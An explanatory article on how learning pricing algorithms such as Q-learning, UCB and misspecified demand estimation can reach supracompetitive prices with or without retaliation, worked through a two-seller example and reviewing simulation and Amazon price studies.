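# How Learning Algorithms Reach High Prices Without Threats or Punishment

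## How can prices rise above the competitive level without any threat of retaliation?

A pricing algorithm is a computer program that sets the price of a product and revises it as new sales data come in. Airlines and hotels have used such programs for decades, and online retailers and petrol stations now use them too. Many of the newer programs learn by charging different prices, recording what each one earned and gradually shifting towards those that earned most. Since about 2015, economists and competition authorities have asked whether rival sellers using such programs will charge more than competition would allow.

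The literature review in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that margins in German petrol retailing rose after both firms in a two-firm local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The rise in margins doesn't show how prices became high. In the textbook explanation, each seller keeps its price high because a cut would bring retaliation. Yet some learning algorithms reach high prices even though they cannot retaliate. A small worked example shows why that is puzzling.

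### A market with two sellers

The numbers come from Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, who used them for computer simulations. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products, and production costs nothing. In each period a seller that charges p while its rival charges q sells

d = 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6q

units and earns p × d. If the seller raises its own price by 0.10 it loses 0.09 units of sales. If the rival raises its price by the same amount, the seller gains 0.06 units, because some of the rival's customers switch.

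If the rival's price stays at q, the seller's profit is 0.48p − 0.9p² + 0.6pq, which peaks where its slope, 0.48 − 1.8p + 0.6q, equals zero. The best reply to q is therefore p = (0.48 + 0.6q) / 1.8. At the competitive price, also called the Nash price, both sellers are giving their best reply, so neither gains by changing its price alone. Setting p = q in the formula gives 1.2p = 0.48, or p = 0.4. Even under full competition, this price is above the sellers' cost of zero because each seller has some customers who prefer its product.

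A single owner of both products would choose the price that maximises their combined profit. With the same price p on both, each product sells 0.48 − 0.3p units and earns p(0.48 − 0.3p), which is largest at p = 0.8. This joint-monopoly price is higher than the competitive price of 0.4 because the owner still earns money from a customer who switches from one product to the other. Any price above 0.4 is supracompetitive.

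If each seller can choose only between these two prices, four outcomes are possible:

| Own price | Rival's price | Own profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.144 | 0.144 |

A seller earns more by charging the low price of 0.4, whatever its rival charges. It earns 0.24 instead of 0.192 if the rival charges 0.8, and 0.144 instead of nothing if the rival charges 0.4. But when both sellers charge 0.4, each earns a quarter less than if both had charged 0.8. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the choice that is better for each player separately leaves both worse off.

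A seller gains even more from cutting its price when it can pick any price. The best reply to 0.8 is (0.48 + 0.48) / 1.8, or about 0.533, which earns the seller 0.256, a third more than staying at 0.8, and leaves the rival with 0.064. If both sellers stay at 0.8, each passes up this gain in every period, either because something makes it not worth taking or because the sellers have failed to discover it.

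### How a threat keeps prices up

Repeated competition can make the gain from undercutting not worth taking. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) gives a simple example of a rule that does this. A seller starts at the high price and stays there as long as every seller has always priced at least that high. If anyone has ever priced lower, the seller charges the competitive price. This is a reward-punishment strategy, and economists call this unforgiving form a grim trigger.

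Whether the threat works depends on how much sellers care about later profits. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit next period. In the example, holding the price at 0.8 for ever is worth 0.192 / (1 − δ). Cutting it to 0.533 brings 0.256 once and then 0.144 in every later period, which is worth 0.256 + 0.144δ / (1 − δ). Holding is worth at least as much as cutting when δ is about 0.57 or more. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, do the same calculation for two sellers of identical goods, where the undercutter captures the whole market and the price war then destroys all profit, and find a threshold of one half. With three sellers it rises to two thirds, since each has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by undercutting. These thresholds are easy to meet for sellers that change prices every day, since a δ of 0.57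 corresponds to an interest rate of 75 percent per period.

Sellers must also be willing to carry out the punishment when the time comes. They would be willing to return to 0.4, because 0.4 is the best reply to 0.4.

All this requires a seller to know when its rival has cut its price. In a steady market, as Ivaldi and colleagues point out, a seller can infer this from its own sales without seeing the rival's price. A seller charging 0.8 in the example sells 0.24 units when its rival charges the same, 0.08 when the rival drops to 0.533 and none when the rival drops to 0.4. Random swings in demand make this inference less reliable. In a model Ivaldi and colleagues use to illustrate the problem, demand sometimes falls to zero, so a seller with no sales cannot tell whether demand has disappeared or its rival has undercut it. Threats can still keep prices high in that model, but only if the sellers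 start a price war of limited length every time sales fall to zero, even when nobody has cheated, and only if demand disappears in fewer than half of all periods.

To retaliate, a seller needs some evidence of what its rival did and a pricing rule that uses this evidence to set its next price. Harrington's definition of collusion centres on this link between what one firm does now and what the others do later. High prices alone do not qualify, because a government price floor would also produce them and nobody would say that the sellers had colluded.

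### What a learning algorithm does

A seller that does not know its demand has to learn about it by trying different prices. Exploration means charging a price that does not currently look best in order to learn how much it earns. Most of these tests earn less than the price that looks best, but a program that never explores can permanently miss a better one. In the simplest scheme, epsilon-greedy, the program picks a price at random in a small share of periods, epsilon, and charges the price that looks best in the rest.

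A bandit algorithm is a rule for choosing repeatedly among a fixed set of options when each choice reveals only its own payoff. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". For a seller, each possible price is one machine, and charging 0.8 for one period reveals the profit at 0.8 but not what 0.4 would have earned. Bandit algorithms differ in how they explore. One popular rule, UCB, favours prices with a high average profit but adds a bonus to prices that have seldom been tried. It will eventually find the best price for a lone seller facing stable demand.

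Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the value of each action and adjusts it towards the payoffs that follow. It can keep separate estimates for different situations, called states, which the designer defines. If the state is the pair of prices charged last period, the program has one set of estimates for when both firms charged 0.8 and another for when the rival dropped to 0.4, so it can learn to charge different prices in the two cases. If the designer provides no state, the program keeps only one estimate per price and works much like a bandit algorithm.

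Proofs that these methods find the best action assume that the environment stays the same while the program learns. A rival that is also learning breaks that assumption. The seller's statistical model is then misspecified, meaning that it omits something that affects the outcome, in this case the rival's price. A bandit algorithm treats the price 0.8 as having a stable average profit plus noise, but in the example 0.8 earns 0.192 against one rival price and nothing against another. The program averages over whatever mix of rival prices it happened to meet and treats the variation as noise. Firms may have ordinary reasons for using such a model. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, mention that firms often cannot follow rivals' prices in real time, and that a model with fewer variables is easier to estimate and compute.

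### Programs that learned to punish

The best-known study of learning algorithms in a pricing game found that they did use threats. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) set two Q-learners against each other in a simulated market. Each could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, and each stored both prices from the previous period. Each program therefore had 3,375 values to estimate, one for each of the 15 prices in each of 225 possible states. The programs began by pricing at random and gradually explored less. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped a session once the price with the highest estimated value had not changed for either program, in any state, for 100,000 periods.

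They measured the result with a profit gain that is 0 percent at competitive profits and 100 percent at monopoly profits. The average gain was between 70 and 90 percent across a grid of 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration, and about 85 percent in their main experiment. In the two-seller example above, an 85 percent gain would mean a profit of about 0.185 for each seller, compared with 0.144 under competition and 0.192 at the joint-monopoly price.

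A high profit gain does not show that threats produced it, even when the programs can remember what their rivals did. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that Q-learners with this kind of memory have a positive probability of settling on a high price simply because no program tried undercutting while they were still exploring. To test for punishment directly, Calvano and colleagues waited until a session had settled, forced one program to cut its price for a single period, and then let both programs carry on as they had learned to.

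The other program responded by cutting its own price. In sessions that had settled at a price of 1.78, for instance, it cut by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the first cut. (Production costs were 1 in this market, so these prices are not on the same scale as those in the example.) Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the program that cut first earned less than it would have by keeping its price; in the sessions at 1.78, it lost 3 or 4 percent of its discounted profits. After a small forced cut, both programs went even lower before raising their prices again. This further drop fits punishment well, but it is hard to explain if prices were merely returning to a resting point after a disturbance, because they would then be expected to rise without falling further first.

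A threat of retaliation requires memory of past prices and enough weight on future profits, and as expected, gains were small without either one. When the researchers lowered δ, the weight on future profits, from 0.95 in the main experiment to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16 percent, of which up to 12 points could come from rounding on the price grid. Programs with no memory of past prices gained only slightly more than the grid alone would produce.

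Baek and colleagues object that such results appear only when the designer has carefully calibrated the state, the discount factor and the exploration rate. The tests just described confirm this for the state and the discount factor, but the objection is weaker for exploration, because the gain varied little across the grid. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) adds, in its survey of later studies, that an imperfect view of rivals' actions weakens this kind of collusion only modestly. Learning time is a more serious limit on what the experiment implies for real markets. At the middle of the grid, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes, although their profits began to rise well before that.

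### Why a program without memory cannot do the same

To punish, a program must charge 0.8 after a period in which its rival charged 0.8, and 0.4 after a period in which the rival cut its price. A program without states keeps only one estimate per price, so it cannot distinguish these situations and cannot punish. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, makes the same point by noting that a learner cannot learn tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the rival's last move, if its state leaves out the last round of play. Hansen and colleagues note that a program that sees its rival's prices but ignores them behaves exactly like one that never saw them.

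A rival's price cut lowers the average profit a program has recorded for the high price, and enough cuts in a row will make the program abandon that price. Suppose a seller always picks the price with the higher average profit. It has charged 0.8 a hundred times and earned 0.192 each time, and its average for 0.4 is 0.144. If its rival then drops to 0.4, the seller earns nothing at 0.8, but one such period only lowers that price's average from 0.192 to 0.190. It takes 34 such periods in a row before the average falls below 0.144 and the seller switches to 0.4. A slump in demand that wiped out its sales for 34 periods would have the same effect.

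This slow reaction also would not deter a rival of the same type. A threat works only on a seller that connects a price cut today with lower profits later. A program that records only each period's profit and the price that earned it cannot make that connection. While the rival is undercutting, it records a profit of 0.24 for the low price, which is more than the 0.192 it earned before.

Threats cannot explain high prices among sellers like these, so in theory they should charge the competitive price. The memoryless programs in Calvano and colleagues' test came close to it, but others have not. The same article discusses a simulation published by Waltman and Kaymak in 2008, in which Q-learners chose how much to produce. The versions with no memory and no concern for the future held back output, and so kept prices up, even more than the versions that could in principle have punished one another.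 Hansen and colleagues found that pairs of UCB sellers, neither of which took any account of the other's price, ended close to 0.8 when demand was nearly free of noise and close to 0.4 when it was very noisy. Whether memoryless programs reach the competitive price therefore depends on how they explore and how they revise their estimates.

Whether high prices depend on threats also affects which remedies work. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* proposes adding a penalty to the learning rule to remove collusive outcomes that rest on threats. The penalty requires each program to observe its competitors' actions, so it does not address high prices that arise when sellers make no threats and do not observe those actions.

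A memoryless seller can stay at 0.8 because a mistaken estimate keeps it from detecting the 0.256 it could earn by cutting its price. Researchers have traced such mistakes to several features of learning. Price tests by separate programs can become synchronized, so that each seller tries the high price mostly when its rival is trying it too. A demand model that omits the rival's price then attributes the effect of the rival's price changes to the seller's own. Some Q-learners update only the estimate for the price they have just charged, so their estimates for every other price can be outdated, and the errors of separate learners can become correlated. These problems do not arise under all conditions. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) shows that sellers who ignore one another's prices still reach the competitive price if they keep exploring enough.

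## Why do independent bandit algorithms start testing the same prices at the same time?

Two sellers can test the same prices at the same time without exchanging any information, as long as their programs follow the same rule and have recorded the same results. If the rule has no random element, programs with identical records charge the same price in the next period. In a market that treats the sellers alike, both then earn the same profit, so their records stay identical and they keep charging the same price as each other. Hansen and colleagues proved that two sellers using UCB, a standard bandit algorithm, can start matching prices in this way within two periods, and that both then settle on the high price.

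### How UCB chooses a price

For each price, UCB stores the average profit so far and the number of periods, n, in which the seller has charged it. In period t the program calculates an index for every price,

index = average profit + √(2 ln t / n),

and charges the price with the highest index. An untried price has an infinite index, so the program begins by charging every price once. It breaks ties at random.

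The square-root term is UCB's exploration bonus for rarely tried prices. It allows for the chance that an average over a few periods understates a price's true average profit. Because ln t keeps growing, though very slowly, the seller eventually tests a neglected price again. In period 100, for example, the bonus is about 0.43 for a price charged 50 times and about 1.36 for one charged five times. When the sellers in the earlier example choose between 0.4 and 0.8, no profit exceeds 0.24, so the bonuses matter far more than the profits in the early periods.

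For a lone seller facing stable demand, no algorithm has lower long-run regret than UCB. Regret is the profit lost compared with charging the best price in hindsight. UCB uses randomness only to break ties, so two UCB programs with the same past results will otherwise choose the same price.

### Two prices and no noise

The theorem covers two UCB sellers who each choose between a high and a low price in a prisoner's dilemma, with no random noise in demand. From the third period on, their prices always match, and the share of periods at the low price falls towards zero.

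Each seller charges both prices once in the first two periods, in random order. Suppose both happen to choose the same order. Each then has one result for 0.8, a profit of 0.192, and one for 0.4, a profit of 0.144. In period 3 the bonuses are equal, so both charge 0.8, which has the higher average. In period 4 the bonus for 0.4 is larger, because each seller has charged that price only once, and both switch to it. Each earns 0.144 again, because its rival cuts its price too. Neither seller ever earns the 0.24 it would get by charging 0.4 while its rival charged 0.8, so 0.8 still has the higher average in both programs' records.

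From then on, the low price gets only the tests that its bonus forces. If n_H and n_L are the numbers of periods at the high and the low price, both sellers charge 0.4 whenever

√(2 ln t) × (1/√n_L − 1/√n_H) > 0.048,

where 0.048 is the difference between the two average profits. Setting the two sides equal gives the approximate number of low-price periods up to any date:

| Periods so far | Periods at the low price | Share |
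|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 360 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 5,700 | 6% |
| 2,000,000 | 10,800 | 0.5% |

The move to the high price is slow because 0.048 is small compared with the bonuses. But the number of low-price tests grows no faster than the logarithm of time, so their share approaches zero.

The sellers are just as likely to begin in opposite orders. One charges 0.8 while the other charges 0.4, and in the next period they swap. Each has now earned nothing at 0.8 and 0.24 at 0.4. Both have found out that undercutting pays, and one might expect competition to follow. But their records are again identical, so from period 3 on they move together. Every later test of 0.8 earns 0.192 and every later test of 0.4 earns 0.144, which gradually dilutes the first results. After six trials of each price, both averages stand at exactly 0.16, and further joint trials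 put the high price ahead. (If the sellers break this tie differently, they charge different prices in period 13 and swap in period 14. Their records then match once more, so the tie only delays the move to 0.8.)

This depends on having only two prices, because the sellers' records are then equal whichever order they start in. With three prices, the records can differ from the outset. If one seller tries 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in that order while the other tries 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, the first tests 0.4 against a rival price of 0.6 and the second tests it against 0.8. Their averages for 0.4 differ, so exact lockstep is no longer certain. For larger sets of prices, and for markets with noise, Hansen and colleagues relied on simulations.

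### What noise in demand changes

Noise gives the two programs different records. Suppose both sellers charge 0.8 in the same period, and by chance one sells more than usual. That seller now has a higher average for 0.8 and will keep charging it a little longer than its rival. Their next tests of 0.4 can therefore fall in different periods. A seller that charges 0.4 alone earns 0.24 and learns that undercutting is profitable.

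If the noise is strong, the two programs test prices almost independently for many periods, and both learn that the low price earns more. Once both charge it most of the time, its average earnings settle near 0.144. They still test 0.8 occasionally, but seldom at the same time, so those tests earn almost nothing and the average for 0.8 falls below 0.144. Both sellers then stay at the competitive price. Hansen and colleagues have no formula for how much noise this takes, but they simulated the example market at seven noise levels.

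The simulated sellers chose among 91 prices from 0.10 to 1.00 for 2 million periods. They used a refined version of UCB that gives smaller bonuses to prices with steady profits and discards any price that is clearly worse than another price. Each period's profit included a random error, drawn separately for each seller. The signal-to-noise ratio measures how informative a single test of a price is. At a ratio of 10, the error lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and at a ratio of 0.1, it lies between −10 and 10. The researchers ran 500 markets at each ratio and recorded the prices of the last 1,000 periods. For comparison, they let a single owner of both products learn with the same algorithm.

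| Signal-to-noise ratio | Largest error | Median price, two sellers | Median price, single owner | Runs in which the two sellers' prices were within one cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±10 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 3% |
| 0.2 | ±5 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 4% |
| 0.4 | ±2.5 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 7% |
| 1 | ±1 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 25% |
| 2.5 | ±0.4 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 54% |
| 5 | ±0.2 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 64% |
| 10 | ±0.1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 69% |

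As tests become more informative, the two sellers' prices rise and move closer together. This happens even when demand is noisy. At a ratio of 10, the error in a single period can still be twice the 0.048 difference between 0.192 and 0.144. At the highest noise level, the error can be up to 10, about 70 times the competitive profit. That much noise also hampered the single owner, whose median price was only 0.66. At moderate noise, however, poor learning does not explain the competing sellers' low prices, because at a ratio of 0.4 the single owner reached 0.76 while they charged 0.48.

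The pattern did not depend on the details of the algorithm or the market. After 10 million periods, the median price at the highest ratio was still between 0.70 and 0.73 with or without the refinement to UCB's bonus, and between 0.66 and 0.79 with another index rule or a different demand curve.

Two further sets of simulations tested whether synchronized price tests cause the high prices or merely accompany them. In the first, both sellers used epsilon-greedy and picked a random price 1 percent of the time, so their tests fell in unrelated periods. The median price was 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. In the second, one seller used UCB and its rival copied each price immediately, which made the correlation perfect. The median price was 0.80 in the quietest market and 0.65 in the noisiest, compared with 0.47 in the noisiest market when both sellers learned separately.

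These results make a good case that the correlation matters, although neither control quite matches the main experiment. Epsilon-greedy differs from UCB in more than the timing of its tests. And when a rival copies a seller's every price, 0.8 is that seller's best price. Two UCB sellers that always charge the same price collect the same data, but either one would profit from cutting its price alone. Neither learns this, because its estimate of the effect of its own price includes an effect of its rival's price, an error known as omitted-variable bias.

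The timing of the noise may matter as well as its size. Hansen and colleagues also varied the noise over time. When it began at ±2.5 and shrank, the median price ended at 0.74, compared with 0.48 under constant noise. When it grew, the median stayed between 0.44 and 0.53, however little noise there was at the start. They conclude that the initial experiments, when the sellers have little data, drive the outcome. The runs with growing noise support this only weakly. In the case with the least noise, the error passed ±1 after about 22,000 periods, and the final price of 0.53 was between the prices under constant errors of ±1 and ±2.5, so the later noise could explain that price.

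The noise in a test also depends on how the firm runs it. A period in these models can be 15 minutes or 100 customers, and a seller that averages its profit over more customers gets a more precise result. So a large seller of a product with steady sales is more likely than a small seller with a few erratic orders to be in the range where prices rise. In their survey *Collusive Outcomes via Pricing Algorithms*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) suggest that regulators focus on markets where demand is a fairly predictable function of prices. They add that hiding competitors' prices from each seller's algorithm may not help, since this mechanism works without that information.

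### Price correlations on Amazon

Hansen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Amazon prices that Chen, Mislove and Wilson had collected every 25 minutes during parts of 2014 and 2015. For each of 830 products, they compared the two most prominent sellers that offered Prime shipping. The correlations between the two sellers' prices clustered near 0 and near 1, much as they had in the simulations with strong and weak noise.

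The data contained no direct measure of demand, so the researchers used the number of new reviews per day instead. If buyers leave reviews at a roughly constant rate, steady reviews indicate steady demand. In the quarter of products with the steadiest reviews, the two leading sellers' prices were more closely correlated than in the rest. Those prices were also higher relative to other sellers' prices, and this difference was statistically significant.

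Both findings fit the theory, but they could also have other explanations. A change in wholesale costs would move both sellers' prices together, and so would one seller deliberately following the other. The researchers could partly test the second explanation because Chen and colleagues had identified sellers that seemed to use algorithms that respond to competitors' prices. If such algorithms caused the high correlations, pairs that included these sellers should have been the most correlated, but they were the least correlated. The median correlation was 0.54 for pairs with no identified algorithmic seller, 0.22 for pairs with one and 0.14 for pairs with two.

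These figures are evidence against deliberate following by the identified sellers, but they are not evidence that the sellers in the highly correlated pairs used learning algorithms, or any algorithm. A search for sellers that respond to competitors' prices would miss a UCB program, which ignores those prices, but it would also miss many people who set prices by hand. Hansen and colleagues did not observe the sellers' algorithms, their costs or the demand for each product, and the products were not a random sample. They present the correlations as consistent with their mechanism and do not claim that the mechanism produced them.

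### Deterministic and random learners

Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, asked which features of a bandit algorithm determine whether sellers reach the high price. Their proofs cover the prisoner's dilemma with any payoffs and no noise. They measure synchronicity, which is the share of the periods in which a seller charged a given price when its rival charged that price too.

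In the example market, if the rival also charges 0.8 in a share h of the periods when a seller charges 0.8, the seller records an average profit of 0.192h at that price. If the rival also charges 0.4 in a share l of the periods when the seller charges 0.4, the seller records an average of 0.24 − 0.096l at that price. When both shares are 0.9, the averages are 0.173 for the high price and 0.154 for the low price, so the seller prefers 0.8. When both are 0.5, as they would be if each seller tossed a coin every period, the averages are 0.096 and 0.192, so the seller prefers 0.4. If the two shares are equal, the seller prefers 0.8 only when they exceed five sixths. The sellers' choices therefore don't have to match perfectly, but they must be correlated, because Douglas and colleagues prove that the low price has the higher average under uncorrelated choices, whatever the payoffs.

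Two sellers using the same deterministic rule always come to rank the high price first, as long as the rule tries both prices at least once. Both start with no data, so they choose the same price every round and only record profits from matching prices, which are larger at the high price. The general proof does not depend on UCB's formula. UCB with random tie-breaking gives the same result if its exploration bonus is large enough to make the sellers return to the high price after a bad start.

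Epsilon-greedy with a fixed epsilon has the opposite result, because it never stops making random choices. If two sellers both currently prefer 0.8 and each picks one of the two prices at random 1 percent of the time, a random pick of 0.4 almost always meets a rival at 0.8 and earns 0.24. If both kept preferring 0.8, the average for 0.4 would approach 0.2395, against 0.191 for 0.8, so sooner or later a seller switches. The same holds for any two programs that keep a minimum chance of choosing each price, as long as their choice probabilities settle down. If the probabilities keep moving together, the sellers can still misjudge which price earns more. Douglas and colleagues constructed a rule that charges the high price with probability 0.99 in even periods and 0.51 in odd ones. With some payoffs, two sellers using this rule keep recording a higher average for the high price, even though each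 randomizes separately.

A lone seller that keeps testing prices at random after finding its best price loses profit for as long as the program runs. Many programs therefore test at random only early on. For these programs, the outcome depends on the payoffs and on luck.

One such program tests prices at random for a fixed number of periods, then commits to the price with the higher average payoff. If the test lasts one period, both sellers commit to the high price one time in four, because both happened to draw it. This probability falls quickly as the test gets longer. For the payoffs in the example market, a rough approximation by Douglas and colleagues gives about 12 percent after ten periods and 1.5 percent after 20.

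If epsilon instead shrinks gradually, more exploration does not always help. Both sellers usually favour the low price early on, and as their random choices become rarer, the average profit recorded for that price falls towards its matched profit. Their tests of the high price come mostly from the early periods, and if epsilon shrinks slowly, about a quarter of these tests coincide. In the example market, the high price then averages a quarter of 0.192, or 0.048. This is well below the 0.144 earned by matching at the low price, so the sellers stay competitive. But where matching at the high price earns more than four times as much as matching at the low one, the high price's average is likely to overtake the low price's. Early competition then helps bring about the later high prices by lowering the recorded average for the low price.

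Real sellers will rarely run identical programs from the same day. Douglas and colleagues simulated 73,000 pairs of UCB sellers with different exploration settings, and in 41.3 percent of them both sellers ended up ranking the high price first. The same happened in 37.7 percent of another 71,000 simulations, in which one seller started up to 99 periods before the other. Exact symmetry is sufficient for this outcome, but these results show that it is not necessary. The simulations used randomly drawn payoffs, so the percentages do not predict how often high prices would occur in real markets. Small changes in the payoffs or settings often reversed the outcome, with few recognizable patterns.

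### Programs that estimate what other prices would have earned

By contrast, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) prove in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* that sellers using mean-based algorithms end up at the competitive price or very close to it.

UCB averages a price's profit only over the periods in which the seller charged that price. A mean-based algorithm instead averages what each price would have earned over all periods, given what the rivals actually charged, and almost never picks a price whose average is clearly lower than another's. In the example market, the all-period average for 0.4 is at least 0.048 higher than for 0.8, no matter how often the sellers' tests coincide, so a mean-based algorithm abandons 0.8.

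With more than two prices, sellers narrow their choices in steps. They first abandon the prices that are never a best reply to any price a rival might charge. Once those are gone, some of the remaining prices are no longer a best reply to any price still in use, so sellers abandon them too. With linear demand, as in the example, the process ends with one price or two neighbouring prices on the grid, at or next to the competitive level. The proof covers noisy profits and sellers that enter the market at different times.

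A seller cannot observe what its other prices would have earned, but it can estimate this if it chooses prices at random with known probabilities. Exp3, the best-known algorithm of this type, draws prices at random and favours those with good results. If it draws a price that had a 5 percent chance of being chosen, it gives the result twenty times the usual weight to make up for the periods in which it charged something else. Since the draw does not depend on the rival's draw in the same period, a rare test counts in full as evidence about the rival's usual price.

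The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes. Bichler and colleagues consider the known mean-based versions of Exp3 impractical because they explore heavily for so long. In most of their experiments, they used a faster version that the proof does not cover. They compared it with epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling draws a random estimate of each price's profit from a distribution it updates with past results, then charges the price with the highest estimate. Two sellers, each with 21 possible prices, competed for 250,000 periods in five markets, with ten runs per setting.

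Among these four algorithms, only UCB against UCB led to clearly high prices, and even then prices jumped up and down within runs and differed widely between them. Random tie-breaking was the only source of chance in these runs. Because it makes each seller go through the 21 untried prices in random order, it is enough to give the two sellers different records, so the certainty of the two-price theorem does not carry over. When UCB faced one of the other three algorithms, prices ended at or slightly above the competitive level. But prices were noticeably higher when the refined version of UCB faced the basic one, so the two programs need only be similar for prices to rise.

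According to the abstract of the journal version of *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, high prices under UCB vanish as the number of sellers increases. In the experiments in the appendix to the June 2026 version, however, prices fell as more UCB sellers joined but were still above the competitive level with ten. In markets of ten that combined UCB and Exp3 sellers, prices were high only if most sellers used UCB.

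Algorithms that eventually compete can also keep prices high for a long time. Bichler and colleagues simulated markets in which one seller, using Exp3 or Thompson sampling, sold alone for 50,000 periods before a rival with the same algorithm entered. By then, the first seller had learned to charge a high price. It began to cut its price as soon as the rival arrived, but 200,000 periods later prices were still above the competitive level.

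## How do correlated price tests distort a seller's estimate of demand?

A bandit algorithm keeps a separate profit average for every price. Many firms instead use software that estimates a demand curve by fitting a line to past prices and sales, then charges the price at which the line predicts the most profit. If a rival's price tests are correlated with the seller's own, the line has the wrong slope, which changes the price the software charges.

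### How the missing price tilts the line

In the example market, a seller that charges p while its rival charges q sells 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6q units on average. Suppose the seller does not record q. It charges 0.35 in half of its periods and 0.45 in the other half, and fits a straight line to its sales. Its rival tests the same two prices equally often.

If the rival's tests are independent of the seller's, the rival's price averages 0.4 whether the seller charges 0.35 or 0.45. The seller sells 0.405 units at 0.35 and 0.315 at 0.45, so its estimated demand line has the correct slope of −0.9. If both sellers always test the same price at the same time, the seller sells 0.375 units at 0.35 and 0.345 at 0.45, and the slope is only −0.3. Raising its price by 0.10 still reduces the seller's sales by 0.09 units, but the rival's simultaneous increase adds 0.06, so the seller records only the net loss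 of 0.03.

Most cases lie between these two. Let A be the amount by which the rival's price moves, on average, when the seller's own price moves by one. Statisticians calculate it as Cov(p, q) / Var(p), the covariance of the two prices divided by the variance of the seller's own price. With enough data, the fitted slope is

−0.9 + 0.6A.

The term 0.6A is the omitted-variable bias. Random swings in demand that are unrelated to the tests make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. Collecting more data does not remove the bias and only makes the seller more certain of the wrong slope.

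This error makes a seller think it will lose fewer customers from a price rise than it really will. The bias is upward because the slope is negative, so a change from −0.9 to −0.3 is an increase. In their abstract, Hansen and colleagues write that sellers "overestimate the own price sensitivity", which can be confusing because it sounds as if sellers think customers are more sensitive to price than they are. In their online appendix, they add that the estimate is "lower in absolute value".

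The appendix also shows that leaving out the rival's price is harmless if the two prices are uncorrelated, because the omission then only shifts the line's intercept. In the example, the seller fits 0.72 − 0.9p, where 0.72 is 0.48 plus 0.6 times the rival's average price of 0.4. This line correctly predicts what the seller gains or loses by changing its own price, and the profit it predicts is highest at the competitive price of 0.4.

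The outcome also depends on which part of the line a seller has to estimate. Hansen and colleagues summarise a 2015 article by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt on sellers that fit such lines to their own past prices. If the sellers already know the true slope and estimate only the intercept, prices converge to the competitive level. If they know the intercept and estimate only the slope, prices converge to the joint-monopoly level. This happens in the example market because each seller sells 0.48 − 0.3p when both charge p, so a line that must start at 0.48 gets a slope of −0.3.

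### From a wrong slope to a high price

A seller that expects to lose s units of sales for each unit of price keeps raising its price until its sales equal s × p. Up to that point, a small increase earns more on the units it still sells than it loses on the units it no longer sells. With s = 0.9 − 0.6A and both sellers at the same price, this happens when

0.48 − 0.3p = (0.9 − 0.6A)p,

which gives a resting price of

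p = 0.48 / (1.8 − 0.6(1 + A)).

| A | Estimated slope | Resting price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | 0.400 | 0.144 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.457 | 0.157 |
| 0.5 | −0.60 | 0.533 | 0.171 |
| 0.75 | −0.45 | 0.640 | 0.184 |
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.800 | 0.192 |

The price rises slowly at first and then faster, while profit rises quickly at first and then more slowly. At A = 0.5, the price is only a third of the way from the competitive price to the joint-monopoly price, but the sellers already earn more than half of the extra profit.

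Two sellers with A = 0.5 start at a price of 0.4. Each fits the line 0.6 − 0.6p, which puts the best price at 0.5 and predicts sales of 0.30 there. Both move to 0.5, and each sells 0.33 units, more than predicted, because its rival has raised its price too. Each then fits a new line, which puts the best price at 0.525, and the next line puts it at 0.531. The steps shrink until the price settles at 0.533, where each seller sells 0.32 units, exactly as its line predicts. Neither seller's records show any sign of a mistake, but either one could earn about 4 percent more by cutting its price to 0.444 if its rival stayed at 0.533.

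### Conjectural variations

Economists had this formula before pricing algorithms existed. In 1924, Arthur Bowley described sellers who expect rivals to respond to their price changes. The expected response is called a conjectural variation. In the example market, a seller that expects its rival to match half of any price change has a conjecture of 0.5. It expects to lose only 0.6 units of sales for each unit it raises its price, so it chooses the same price as a seller that has estimated a slope of −0.6. In a conjectural-variations equilibrium, each seller charges the most profitable price given its conjecture. If all conjectures are zero, this is the ordinary competitive equilibrium.

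The theory's weakness was that economists had to assume the conjectures, so a modeller could get any price from 0.4 to 0.8 in the example by choosing A. The assumed belief could also be false, since a rival that sets its price at the same moment cannot respond to a change it has not seen. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) describes two attempts to fix this. Bresnahan proposed in 1981 that a conjecture should equal the slope of the rival's actual reaction curve. In the example market, a seller with conjecture A raises its price by 0.6 / (1.8 − 0.6A) for each unit increase in its rival's price. Setting this slope equal to A gives a conjecture of about 0.38 and a price of 0.49. Cabral argued in 1995 that conjectures can serve as shorthand for the outcome of a repeated game that the modeller does not spell out.

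Rivals sometimes do respond to a seller's price changes. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, document that some online retailers use software that does this automatically, so a seller facing such software would be right to expect a response. In their model, these automatic responses can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium.

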